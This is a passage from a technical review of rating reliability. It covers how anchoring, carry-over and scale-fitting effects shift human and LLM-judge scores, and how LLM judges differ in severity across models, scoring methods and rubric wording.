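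Training doesn't fully remove differences in severity. The PACES examiners were selected, trained and monitored. They had written descriptions of each mark, and they assessed the difficulty of the patients before the candidates arrived. Severity still made up 12% of the main-effect variance. More experienced examiners tended to be stricter, so experience didn't bring them to a common standard either. OpenAI's fifteen raters were also trained. None of these studies assigned raters to training at random, so they don't show how much worse the scores would have been without it.

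Clearing up confusion about the scale itself is probably the most promising way to reduce differences between raters. Some WMT annotators stuck to the tick marks and others used the whole slider, and both were sensible readings of the instructions. Knowles and Lo suggest telling annotators which use is wanted, showing them sample translations with an expected range of scores, or showing them pairs of translations and explaining why one deserves a higher score. They leave open whether this would overcome the annotators' own preferences.

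Raters who use the scale in the same way can still disagree about quality. Knowles and Lo warn that keeping only the annotators who agree with each other may throw out legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects. Cortes and Lawrence also caution against trying to remove the subjective part of peer review. Two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references, but that would be a poor way to choose papers.

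Raters can also share a bias, which comparing them with one another won't reveal. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to see either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored about half a point higher on the seven-point scale. A Rasch model or a variance analysis of ratings of the padded reviews would include that half point in its estimates of quality, and adding more evaluators would make those estimates more precise without removing the bias.

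## How earlier scores and surrounding examples shift a rating

A rater whose severity never changes can still give the same response a 6 on one occasion and a 7 on another, depending on what else they have seen. In anchoring, a number the rater has already seen, such as an earlier reviewer's score, pulls the new rating toward it. In carry-over, the responses rated just before shift the new rating, either toward their ratings (assimilation) or away from them (contrast). Raters also fit their scale to the whole set of responses they have seen, so a decent answer may score higher in a weak set than in a strong one.

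In everyday rating, these processes occur together. A rater who has just given a 3 has seen a low number, a weak response and one more member of the set, any of which could affect the next rating. Few studies separate the processes completely.

### Fitting the scale to the set

The best-known account of how people fit a scale to a set is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed. It treats a judgement $J$ as a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank:

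$$J = wR + (1-w)F, \qquad R = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad F = \frac{i-1}{N-1}.$$

Here $S$ is the item's value, and $R$ runs from 0 for the lowest item in the set to 1 for the highest. The set has $N$ items and $i$ is the item's rank from the bottom, so $F$ is the share of the other items below it. The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1.

In this example, $w = 0.5$ and the item being rated has a value of 6. In the set 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, it is halfway up the range, so $R = 0.5$. Three of the other four items are lower, so $F = 0.75$ and $J = 0.625$. In the set 2, 6, 8, 9, 10, $R$ is still 0.5, but only one item is lower, so $F = 0.25$ and $J = 0.375$. On a scale from 1 to 7, where the rating is $1 + 6J$, the same item gets 4.75 in the first set and 3.25 in the second.

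The formula implies that comparing the average ratings of two batches can hide a difference in their quality. Without ties, the ranks in any set average 0.5, however good the set is. The two sets above have average values of 5 and 7. A rater who went only by the range would put their average ratings 1.5 points apart on the 1–7 scale, but with $w = 0.5$ the gap shrinks to 0.75. If every item in a set improves by the same amount, neither $R$ nor $F$ changes, so the ratings stay the same. Real raters also remember material from outside the batch, which should limit how much their ratings adjust to it.

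Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, tested range-frequency theory on satisfaction with payments. Forty students each received 69 small payments in credits and rated every one from 1 to 7. All of them got the same total, but half the students got mostly payments near the top of the range, and the other half got mostly payments near the bottom. The first group's average rating was 4.49, and the second group's was 3.77. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, while a simple comparison with the average payment predicts none. Of the 37 students in the analysis, the full formula fitted 21 best, range alone 8, and rank alone 8. However, the students had seen a chart of the payments in advance, while someone rating chatbot answers usually learns what the set contains only while rating it.

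Similarly, organizers of the WMT translation evaluations wrote in 2018 that judges adjust how they use the scale to the general quality they observe. Knowles and Lo suggest this is another reason to start every annotator on the same calibration set, since it gives them all the same first impression of the range. They leave open whether annotators readjust later, when they see better or worse material. If annotators do, a correction estimated from the calibration set will gradually become less accurate.

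### Carry-over from earlier responses

Early experiments on essay marking mostly found a contrast effect, in which the same mediocre essay scored higher after poor essays than after good ones. The raters were usually inexperienced and marked only a few essays, and professional marking can be quite different.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) studied 67,500 short English essays from a Chinese university entrance examination. A computer randomly assigned the essays to 88 qualified raters, who scored each one out of 20. The researchers counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores were 16 or higher, and controlled for the student's results on other parts of the test. An essay that followed nine high scores got 1.79 points more than one that followed none, or 40% of a standard deviation, but nine in a row is very rare. When the comparison was between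 four high scores and one, which is more common, the difference was 0.59 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

The estimated effect of nine high scores varied by rater, from 0.06 to 4.5 points, and for seven raters it was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was weaker among experienced raters and stronger among those whose scores more often needed a third opinion.

Because the order was random, runs of good essays can't explain the result, but slow changes in a rater's leniency might. A rater who is lenient for an hour will give high scores to an essay and to the nine before it, even if no score influences the next. The statistical model assigns each rater one fixed severity, so a lenient hour would look like assimilation.

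Studies of sports judging have found both assimilation, where a score shifts toward the previous one, and contrast, where it shifts away. Damisch and colleagues found assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, with a partial correlation of 0.31 between the scores of successive athletes. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) reports contrast. Within rounds, the correlations between a judge's successive scores were between −0.19 and −0.36 in six events and about zero in two others.

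The true contrast effect in diving is probably smaller than the published correlations, much of which may be an artifact of the short rounds. A round has eight dives, so after a judge gives the highest score, the next score comes from the other seven, which are lower on average. Even in a random order, this produces an expected correlation of −1/7, or about −0.14, between consecutive scores. The divers also keep the same order in every round, so an unlucky arrangement of strong and weak pairs repeats five or six times.

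One explanation for the mixed results is that raters who see two performances as similar look for further similarities, while those who see them as different look for differences. Damisch and colleagues tested this in experiments that varied how similar two gymnasts seemed, in one case by changing their apparent nationalities. Scores moved toward the previous gymnast's score when the two seemed similar (assimilation) and away from it when they seemed different (contrast). The direction of the shift is still hard to predict in a new rating project, because nobody knows beforehand how similar the raters will find the responses.

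The comparison is cleaner in the WMT data, because the same annotators scored identical sentences twice. As a quality check, the organizers damaged some sentences in translated documents by replacing words with unrelated text. Knowles and Lo compared the two scores for the sentences left untouched. In the 2022 data, untouched sentences that came after at least one damaged sentence scored on average 1.9 points lower out of 100 than in the original document, while those that came before any damage scored 0.26 points higher. The median difference was zero in both cases, so the average drop reflects larger drops in a minority of scores. The pattern also appeared in 2019 and 2020, but not in 2021, and English to Japanese was an exception in 2022.

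This looks like assimilation, but the annotators may have had good reason to lower their scores. If a sentence uses a term consistently with the rest of a document, garbling the rest removes that consistency. Knowles and Lo can't distinguish this effect from annotators simply thinking less of the translation overall. Either way, they recommend excluding these repeated scores from a system's average, because otherwise systems whose output happened to be used for quality checks would score lower.

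When an LLM judge scores many items in one prompt or conversation, earlier items can shift its later scores. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models, all now old, score batches of passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Each batch ended with the same moderately relevant passages, preceded by either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. The models mostly showed a contrast effect, scoring the final passages lower after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. With longer batches, though, Llama 2 70B showed no clear effect or a slight one in the opposite direction.

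*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied conversations in which a model acting as judge had already given a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on code, forum comments or meals. Across 12 models and 84,088 calls, this history shifted the probability of a verdict by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the shift was about twice as large for items on which the model's verdicts varied even without any history. About 7% of the answers could not be classified as yes or no, and depending on what they would have been, the average effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The direction is also unclear, because Temkit describes the shift as assimilation, which the paper's formula gives a positive sign, but the reported average is negative. The advice to open a fresh context for every item makes sense whichever direction the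 shift takes.

### When the judge can see an earlier score

In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. Software can expose an LLM judge to a number in a similar way when it sends a rejected answer back for revision and leaves the old score in the judge's prompt.

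Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on 20 texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored the same texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In the second, a note added that the text was a revision. In the third, the note also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text and condition at each of four settings of sampling randomness. Of the 192,000 calls attempted, 185,271 gave a usable score.

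The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the one with no note at all.

| Judge | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
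| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The intervals are based on only 20 texts and can be wide. Claude's runs from −1.14 to −0.25. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. A small shift in score can still noticeably change a judge's acceptance rate if many of its scores are close to the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by less than a third as much as DeepSeek's, but its acceptance rate fell further. Averaged over the judges, the drop in score was about 0.3 points for creative writing, question answering and summaries, and only 0.05 for code review.

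Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing lower when it was shown an earlier score, and that it made almost no difference whether that score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The average rating was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The probability that the rating would begin with a 5 fell from 93% to practically zero. An anchor in the usual sense should lower the rating more at 1 than at 3.9. This effect resembles a threshold instead, because it depends on whether an earlier score is present and hardly at all on its size. A small Llama model showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger ones barely reacted.

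On another text, a summary, GPT-4.1 behaved more like people in the wheel experiment. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points. The earlier scores averaged about 2.5, and the rating without an anchor was 4.25. Moving 27% of the way toward the earlier score would lower the rating by 0.47 points on average, and the actual drop was 0.43. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to every text, even with the same judge.

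The researchers tested two remedies on the same summary. In one, they told the judge to analyze each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Average with no earlier score | Average with an earlier score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Analyze each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
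| Disregard the earlier score | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

Neither one reduced the drop. The warning raised the anchored scores from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the unanchored scores by about as much. It did stop the new score from rising and falling with the old one, yet the note as a whole still lowered the text's score by nearly half a point.

The warning worked better on a classification task. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort real, human-labelled marketing messages into three compliance categories. On 219 messages, showing a wrong earlier label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. Of 222 other messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

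All the earlier scores in the main experiment were below the pass mark, because the researchers had in mind a workflow in which accepted answers aren't revised. The results therefore don't show whether an earlier 5 would raise a score. They also don't show how much of the drop comes from the number itself, because the judge could infer from any of these scores that the text had failed before, and the study had no condition with an irrelevant number in the same place.

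An earlier score from a real reviewer contains information, unlike the random ones here, and a judge that takes it into account may be more accurate. But the judge's rating is then no longer independent of the reviewer's. Averaging several ratings reduces error most when their errors are independent, and a judge that has seen the previous score will tend to repeat that reviewer's mistakes.

### Scored examples as a deliberate reference

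Some evaluators include a sample response and its score in the judge's instructions, hoping to make the judge's use of the scale more consistent. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each prompt had one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10 and succeeded if the correct one scored higher than all three others. The sample response came from a different prompt, and GPT-5.4 had scored it once beforehand.

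When the judge scored each response once, accuracy was 71.7% without a reference and 72.4% to 73.8% with one, a gain of roughly one to two points. The margin of error on the baseline alone is 2.1 points. A poor response worked slightly better as a reference than a good one, and an example from another category did as well as a good one from the same category, so the benefit probably doesn't come from knowledge of the category. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response, accuracy was 81.5% without a reference and 81.0% to 81.7% with one. They conclude that averaging had already removed the noise that a reference helps reduce.

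This experiment tests whether a reference helps to rank answers to the same prompt, not whether it makes a 7 on one prompt mean the same as a 7 on another.

A simple model of anchoring shows what could go wrong there. Suppose a judge moves a fraction $k$ of the way from its own rating $s$ toward a visible number $a$:

$$s' = s + k(a - s) = (1-k)\,s + k\,a.$$

If $a$ is the same for every response, the judge behaves like a rater whose scores have less spread and a different offset. With $k = 0.27$, a difference of 4 points becomes 2.9, but equally good responses still get equal scores. If one response comes with an 8 and an equally good one comes with a 4, the first scores about 1.1 points higher. Lail and Markham drew a new reference for each prompt, which is harmless for ranking within prompts. For absolute ratings, one fixed example would be safer. However, an example isn't the same as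 an earlier verdict on the response itself, and it may shift ratings much less than in this illustration.

### What isolated scoring removes

Scoring each response in a separate call prevents sequence effects and adjustment to the rest of the batch in an LLM judge, as long as the software doesn't pass along old scores or messages. It also prevents anchoring if the prompt contains no earlier score. Human raters remember earlier responses, but putting all systems' responses in a random order for each rater at least keeps carry-over from systematically favoring one system. Longer pauses may also help, since Attali found in 2011 that assimilation between successive essay scores was weaker when more time had passed.

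Rating items in isolation can also hide real faults. Knowles and Lo describe a study by Voita and colleagues in which annotators judged sentences from English-to-Russian subtitles, first alone and then in consecutive pairs. In 7% of the pairs, annotators accepted both sentences individually but judged them bad together. A judge that sees only one turn of a conversation or one file of a program may miss inconsistencies in the same way. The judge should therefore see the rest of the conversation or program, but not other systems' responses or earlier verdicts.

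Even a judge that sees a single response has to compare it with something. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power. A power of 1 means twice the money gets twice the rating. For two models that they tested in every condition, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the power was about 0.16 to 0.20 when each amount came in a separate prompt, 0.34 to 0.56 when the model could see its own earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when it saw all the amounts together. Winning £10 rates 1.6 times as high as winning £1 at a power of 0.2, and 8.9 times as high at a power of 0.95.

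Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model rating one amount in isolation has to rely on associations learned in training, while a model that is shown all the amounts can spread its ratings over them. Those ratings were of imagined feelings about money, and ratings of response quality may work differently, but isolated quality scores are often compressed too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often gave preferred responses more than 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly less, with many ties. A judge would produce scores like these if it compared every answer with a broad mix of text from its training, much of it far worse, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

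Scoring responses in a batch can spread out the ratings, but each rating then depends on the rest of the batch. Under range-frequency theory, a judge scoring a set that runs from 8 to 9 in quality would put the 8 at the bottom of the scale and the 9 at the top. To get finer distinctions without that dependence, evaluators could show the judge the same few reference responses every time, which keeps the visible part of the comparison set fixed.

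The part of the comparison set that comes from the judge's training is harder to control, and it may change with the request. If a judge compares a poem with other poems and a program with other programs, a 7 for each is a position in a different set, even if the two were rated in separate calls with no earlier scores or examples in the context.

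## How LLM judges differ by model, instructions and version

An LLM judge's rating depends on more than the response, even when the judge is given one response at a time with no earlier scores or examples. A different model may be stricter, and a rearranged rubric may change how the same model uses the scale. The provider may also replace the model with a new version, and software can extract the score from the model's output in several ways.

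### How a judge produces a number

The judge's instructions usually contain the prompt, the response, the criteria and the scale, and some ask for written reasoning before the score. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and chooses each one from a probability distribution. At the point where the score belongs, the model gives every possible score $k$ a raw value $z_k$, and the probability of that score is

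$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. As $T$ approaches 0, the model almost always writes the most likely score.

From this distribution the software can draw one score at random, take the most likely score (the mode), or compute the mean, $\bar S = \sum_k k\,P(k)$. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two responses:

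| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0 |

The mode is 8 for both A and B, so they tie, but the mode doesn't reflect the judge's leaning toward 9 for A and toward 7 for B. If one score is drawn at random for each, A scores higher 61% of the time, they tie 34% of the time, and B scores higher about 5% of the time. Comparing the means, 8.25 for A and 7.45 for B, always puts A ahead.

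*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the mode of a judge's score distribution with using the mean. In one setup, judges scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9. Accuracy was the share of 2,985 labelled pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with a tie counting as half right. When GPT-4o gave no reasoning, accuracy was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. The mode tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean was right 72% of the time. Across four judges, two benchmarks and several formats, including side-by-side comparison, the mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

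GPT-4o's modal score tied on 20% of pairs with a 99-point scale, slightly more than with a 9-point scale. The judge apparently still put most of its probability on a few numbers, much as Landesberg's judge used only about 20 of its 100 points. Using the mean rounded to the nearest whole number, instead of the mode, cut ties on the 99-point scale to 3%.

Written reasoning narrows a judge's score distribution. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation for GPT-4o averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Once the reasoning reaches a verdict, the score mostly follows from it, so the mean adds little to the mode. When the judge skipped the reasoning, the accuracy of the mean rose from 72.7% to 79.3% for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4o. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models' reasoning may well improve accuracy more than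 the narrower distribution reduces it. An evaluator who wants both the reasoning and the information in the distribution can run the whole judgement several times and average the scores, which also captures variation between lines of reasoning. Lail and Markham gained about ten points of accuracy that way.

The narrow band of high scores makes ties more common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 open-weight judges score preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of ratings matched the response's most frequent score, compared with 40–50% for the least consistent. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied on 42.5%, while InternLM2.5 20B tied on 69%. A ten-point scale reduced Llama 3 70B's ties to 27.1%.

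Taking the mean of the distribution raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points in that study. So did asking whether the response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. But those probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and tracked human ratings less closely than the mean did.

All of this helps to rank responses scored by one judge, but it doesn't correct for differences in severity between judges. If one judge's whole score distribution is two points lower than another's, its mean is also two points lower.

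### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli's study is the fullest measurement of that severity. It covers the 977 Portuguese exam essays already described and 1,400 English school essays. The 12 judges come from four providers, and all ran on the hosting service Amazon Bedrock. All 12 scored each Portuguese essay three times, and 11 of them also scored each English essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Because the judges in each language scored the same essays, the difference between two judges' average scores measures how much more severe one is than the other.

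The Portuguese results, on the scale of 0 to 1,000:

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | .24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .32 |
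| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with the human scores, yet their averages are 149 points apart. Differences in average or spread don't affect a correlation, because its formula subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's standard deviation. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, falls when a judge is uniformly harsh, but it also falls for other reasons. For example, Qwen3 32B has a lower kappa than Claude Opus 4.6 even though its average is 92 points closer to the human one.

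The correlations are low partly because the human scores also contain errors. Two trained people scored every English essay, and their scores correlated with each other at .62 to .77 across the essay sets. The best LLM judge on each set correlated with one of those people at .51 to .69.

Those two people's averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the averages of the strictest and most lenient of the 11 judges differed by 15–33%. The extremes of 11 raters will naturally be further apart than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's, though the people had been trained for the job and the judges had only a written guide.

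In the Portuguese scores, severity varied between judges with a standard deviation of 64 points. An evaluator can remove these differences by adding a constant to each judge's scores. Judges also reacted differently to particular essays, with a standard deviation of 59 points, and adding a constant can't remove that variation.

Human disagreement is a poor guide to where LLM judges will give unexpected ratings. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had also rated. They fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the LLMs', and measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion differed from the Rasch predictions. The two groups' quality estimates had a rank correlation of .37, but the sizes of their deviations correlated at only .09.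 With just the expert humans and the seven largest LLMs, the figures were .69 and .09. The LLMs' ratings deviated most on faithfulness to the source, and the people's on coherence. An evaluator who has humans review only the cases that people find hard would miss many that are hard for the LLM judge.

Sunkavalli also asked whether severity distorts the ranking of judges, since developers often pick a judge by its agreement with human scores. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on a random half of the essays, subtracted them on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was .029, which is unremarkable given how often random relabelling of the corrections produced reversals of up to .107. This null result is weak evidence that severity doesn't distort the ranking, because the test could detect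 only reversals above about .11, and the best and worst of the 12 judges differed by just .20 in kappa. The test also didn't examine whether severity affects the ranking of the systems that the judges score.

### Stable scores that are still wrong

Averaging repeated calls is a common remedy for an unreliable judge, and it works on one kind of error. If a judge scores an essay $k$ times, the typical distance between its average and the score that an average judge would give is

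$$\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge, prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge, essay}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{k}}.$$

Averaging several calls reduces only the last of Sunkavalli's four variances (4,048, 245, 3,471 and 1,877). The typical error therefore falls from 98 points for one call to 92 for the average of three and 88 for the average of infinitely many. Any error that all the judges share would add to these figures.

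The scores were already stable at the temperature of 0.7 that Sunkavalli used. Nine of the twelve judges reached a standard reliability threshold of .80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the remaining variation, depending on the judge, and moved the judges' average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a judge more consistent with little change in how severely it scores.

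On three of the four English essay sets, even the most accurate judge, averaged over three calls, had a larger error against the human scores than two trained raters had against each other. On one of those sets, the judge's error was 3.54 points and the human raters' was 1.88. Repeated calls share the judge's severity and any tendency to rate a particular response too high or too low, so getting the same 6 from every call doesn't show that the score is accurate.

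### Judges on a scale that people calibrated

Severity in points depends on the scale and on the human scores used for comparison. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used human ratings whose structure had been studied more closely. In that corpus, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments for hatefulness by answering ten questions about each comment, ranging from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. A many-facet Rasch model had already placed the comments and questions on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol kept those human values fixed, had nine LLMs answer the same questions about 70 comments that many people had rated, and estimated each LLM's severity and its thresholds between answers.

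A severe rater in this setting is slow to choose the more hateful of two answers. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily.

| Judge | Severity (logits) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 |
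| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 |

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B differ in severity by 1.09 logits. Since $e^{1.09}$ is about 3, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers are three times GPT-5.4's for the same comment and question. Across a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe, meaning that they rated the same comments as less hateful (correlation .52). If someone monitoring a website replaced an old judge with a more capable one, comments could appear to become less hateful even if what people wrote hadn't changed.

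A single severity score per judge leaves out a good deal, because severity varied with the question and the group under attack. Every LLM labeled comments as hate speech overall more readily than its general severity predicted, but most flagged dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of the human raters but 11% of the LLMs rated it as a call for mass killing, although both groups agreed that it was violent. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

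The study's other main result concerns the answer categories. Most questions offered five answers, such as a range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A scale like that works only if its thresholds, the points where each answer becomes more likely than the one before it, rise in order. For example, a comment might have to reach 2 before "neither agree nor disagree" becomes more likely than "disagree", but only 1 before "agree" becomes more likely than "neither". "Disagree" is then more likely than "neither" everywhere below 2, and "agree" is more likely than "neither" everywhere above 1, so the middle answer is never the most likely and doesn't correspond to any part of the scale.

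Sachdeva and Boudol checked this with a scale built only from the LLMs' ratings of 5,990 comments. The thresholds rose in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Two questions had one step out of order, and the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order. Yet the LLMs agreed with one another on the violence question more than human raters did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758 compared with .697, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can agree this well even when the thresholds are out of order if they all switch from one end of the scale to the other at the same comments.

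The questions are probably partly at fault. The corpus's creators had found that people didn't use the five answers properly on these three questions either, and merged the five answers into two. An evaluator who finds disordered thresholds can do the same. Averaging the original answers as if they were equally spaced would give weight to distinctions that the judges never made.

### What the instructions change

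A judge is a model together with its instructions, and small edits to the instructions can change many individual scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept the responses and criteria fixed and changed only how a five-point rubric was presented. The table gives GPT-4o's results at temperature 0 on 2,780 responses that people had also scored.

| Rubric | Scores that changed | Correlation with human scores |
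|---|---|---|
| Described from 1 up to 5 | (baseline) | .615 |
| Described from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | .623 |
| Described in random order | 22.6% | .630 |
| Letters E to A instead of 1 to 5 | 18.2% | .606 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | .617 |

About a fifth of the scores changed, but their correlation with human scores hardly did. Someone who validated both sets of instructions against human scores would find them equally good and might then mix the scores they produce. Smaller models were less consistent, with the reversed rubric changing 28.6% of scores from Qwen3 32B and 46.2% from Qwen3 8B.

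These percentages overstate how much a system's average score would change. The experiment had no condition that repeated the original instructions, and hosted models' outputs can vary slightly between calls even at temperature 0, so some of the changes may be noise. The percentages also count both increases and decreases, which can partly cancel in an average. For most of the judges, the distribution of scores kept roughly the same shape when the order or labels changed.

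Adding a reference answer had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o's instructions included a model answer worth 5, 45.5% of its scores changed, and the average change across all responses was 0.56 points. Agreement with human scores improved for most judges, and a full-mark reference worked at least as well as any other. References worth 1 to 4 pulled three judges' scores toward the reference's score, a form of the anchoring already described. Li, Dou and colleagues began the study after they gave a judge of a financial assistant an example of a 4-point response and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. A full-mark reference is therefore a reasonable addition, but scores from before and after adding it are not on the same scale.

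Agreement between LLM and human ratings also varies with the length of the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. The paper measures agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one rater scores uniformly higher than another. Agreement between the LLMs' average and the students' average was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .805 on 0–10 and .840 on 0–100.

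That is weak evidence for preferring 0–5. The ranking of the scales varied by benchmark, and 0–10 came out best on open-ended chat questions. The students may also explain part of the dip, since a few erratic raters on one scale would lower its agreement with any judge. The reliability of the six men's ratings fell from .904 on the 0–5 scale to .836 on 0–10, while the six women's stayed at .93.

Comparing each LLM with itself on all 5,497 items gives a firmer result. If a judge stretched one internal score to fit the scale it was given, its ratings would match after rescaling. The ratings nearly matched for sentence similarity and toxicity, with average agreement across scales of about .94 to .95. For open-ended chat questions, average agreement was .74, ranging from .48 for Mistral 7B to .87 for Llama 3.3 70B. Doubling a score out of 5 therefore doesn't reliably give the score out of 10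 that the same judge would have given, least of all on the open-ended work that people most often give LLM judges.

Changing the structure of the rubric can affect a judge's severity as much as changing the model. In Sunkavalli's main data, judges gave five sub-scores that added up to the total. When they gave the same essays one overall score instead, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Asking for the sub-scores in separate calls roughly halved the median halo effect among the six cheaper judges, from .31 to .16.

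Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, so that the one about genocide came first and the one about sentiment came last. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine judges. Their odds of choosing the less hateful of two adjacent answers rose by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

Rewording a rubric can change which judges are stricter than others. Sunkavalli rewrote the rubric in each language without changing its meaning, then ranked the judges by severity. In Portuguese, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of .89 with the original, so about 94% of pairs of judges stayed in the same order. In English, tau was .56, or 78% of pairs. A judge's severity offset estimated under one wording may therefore be wrong under another.

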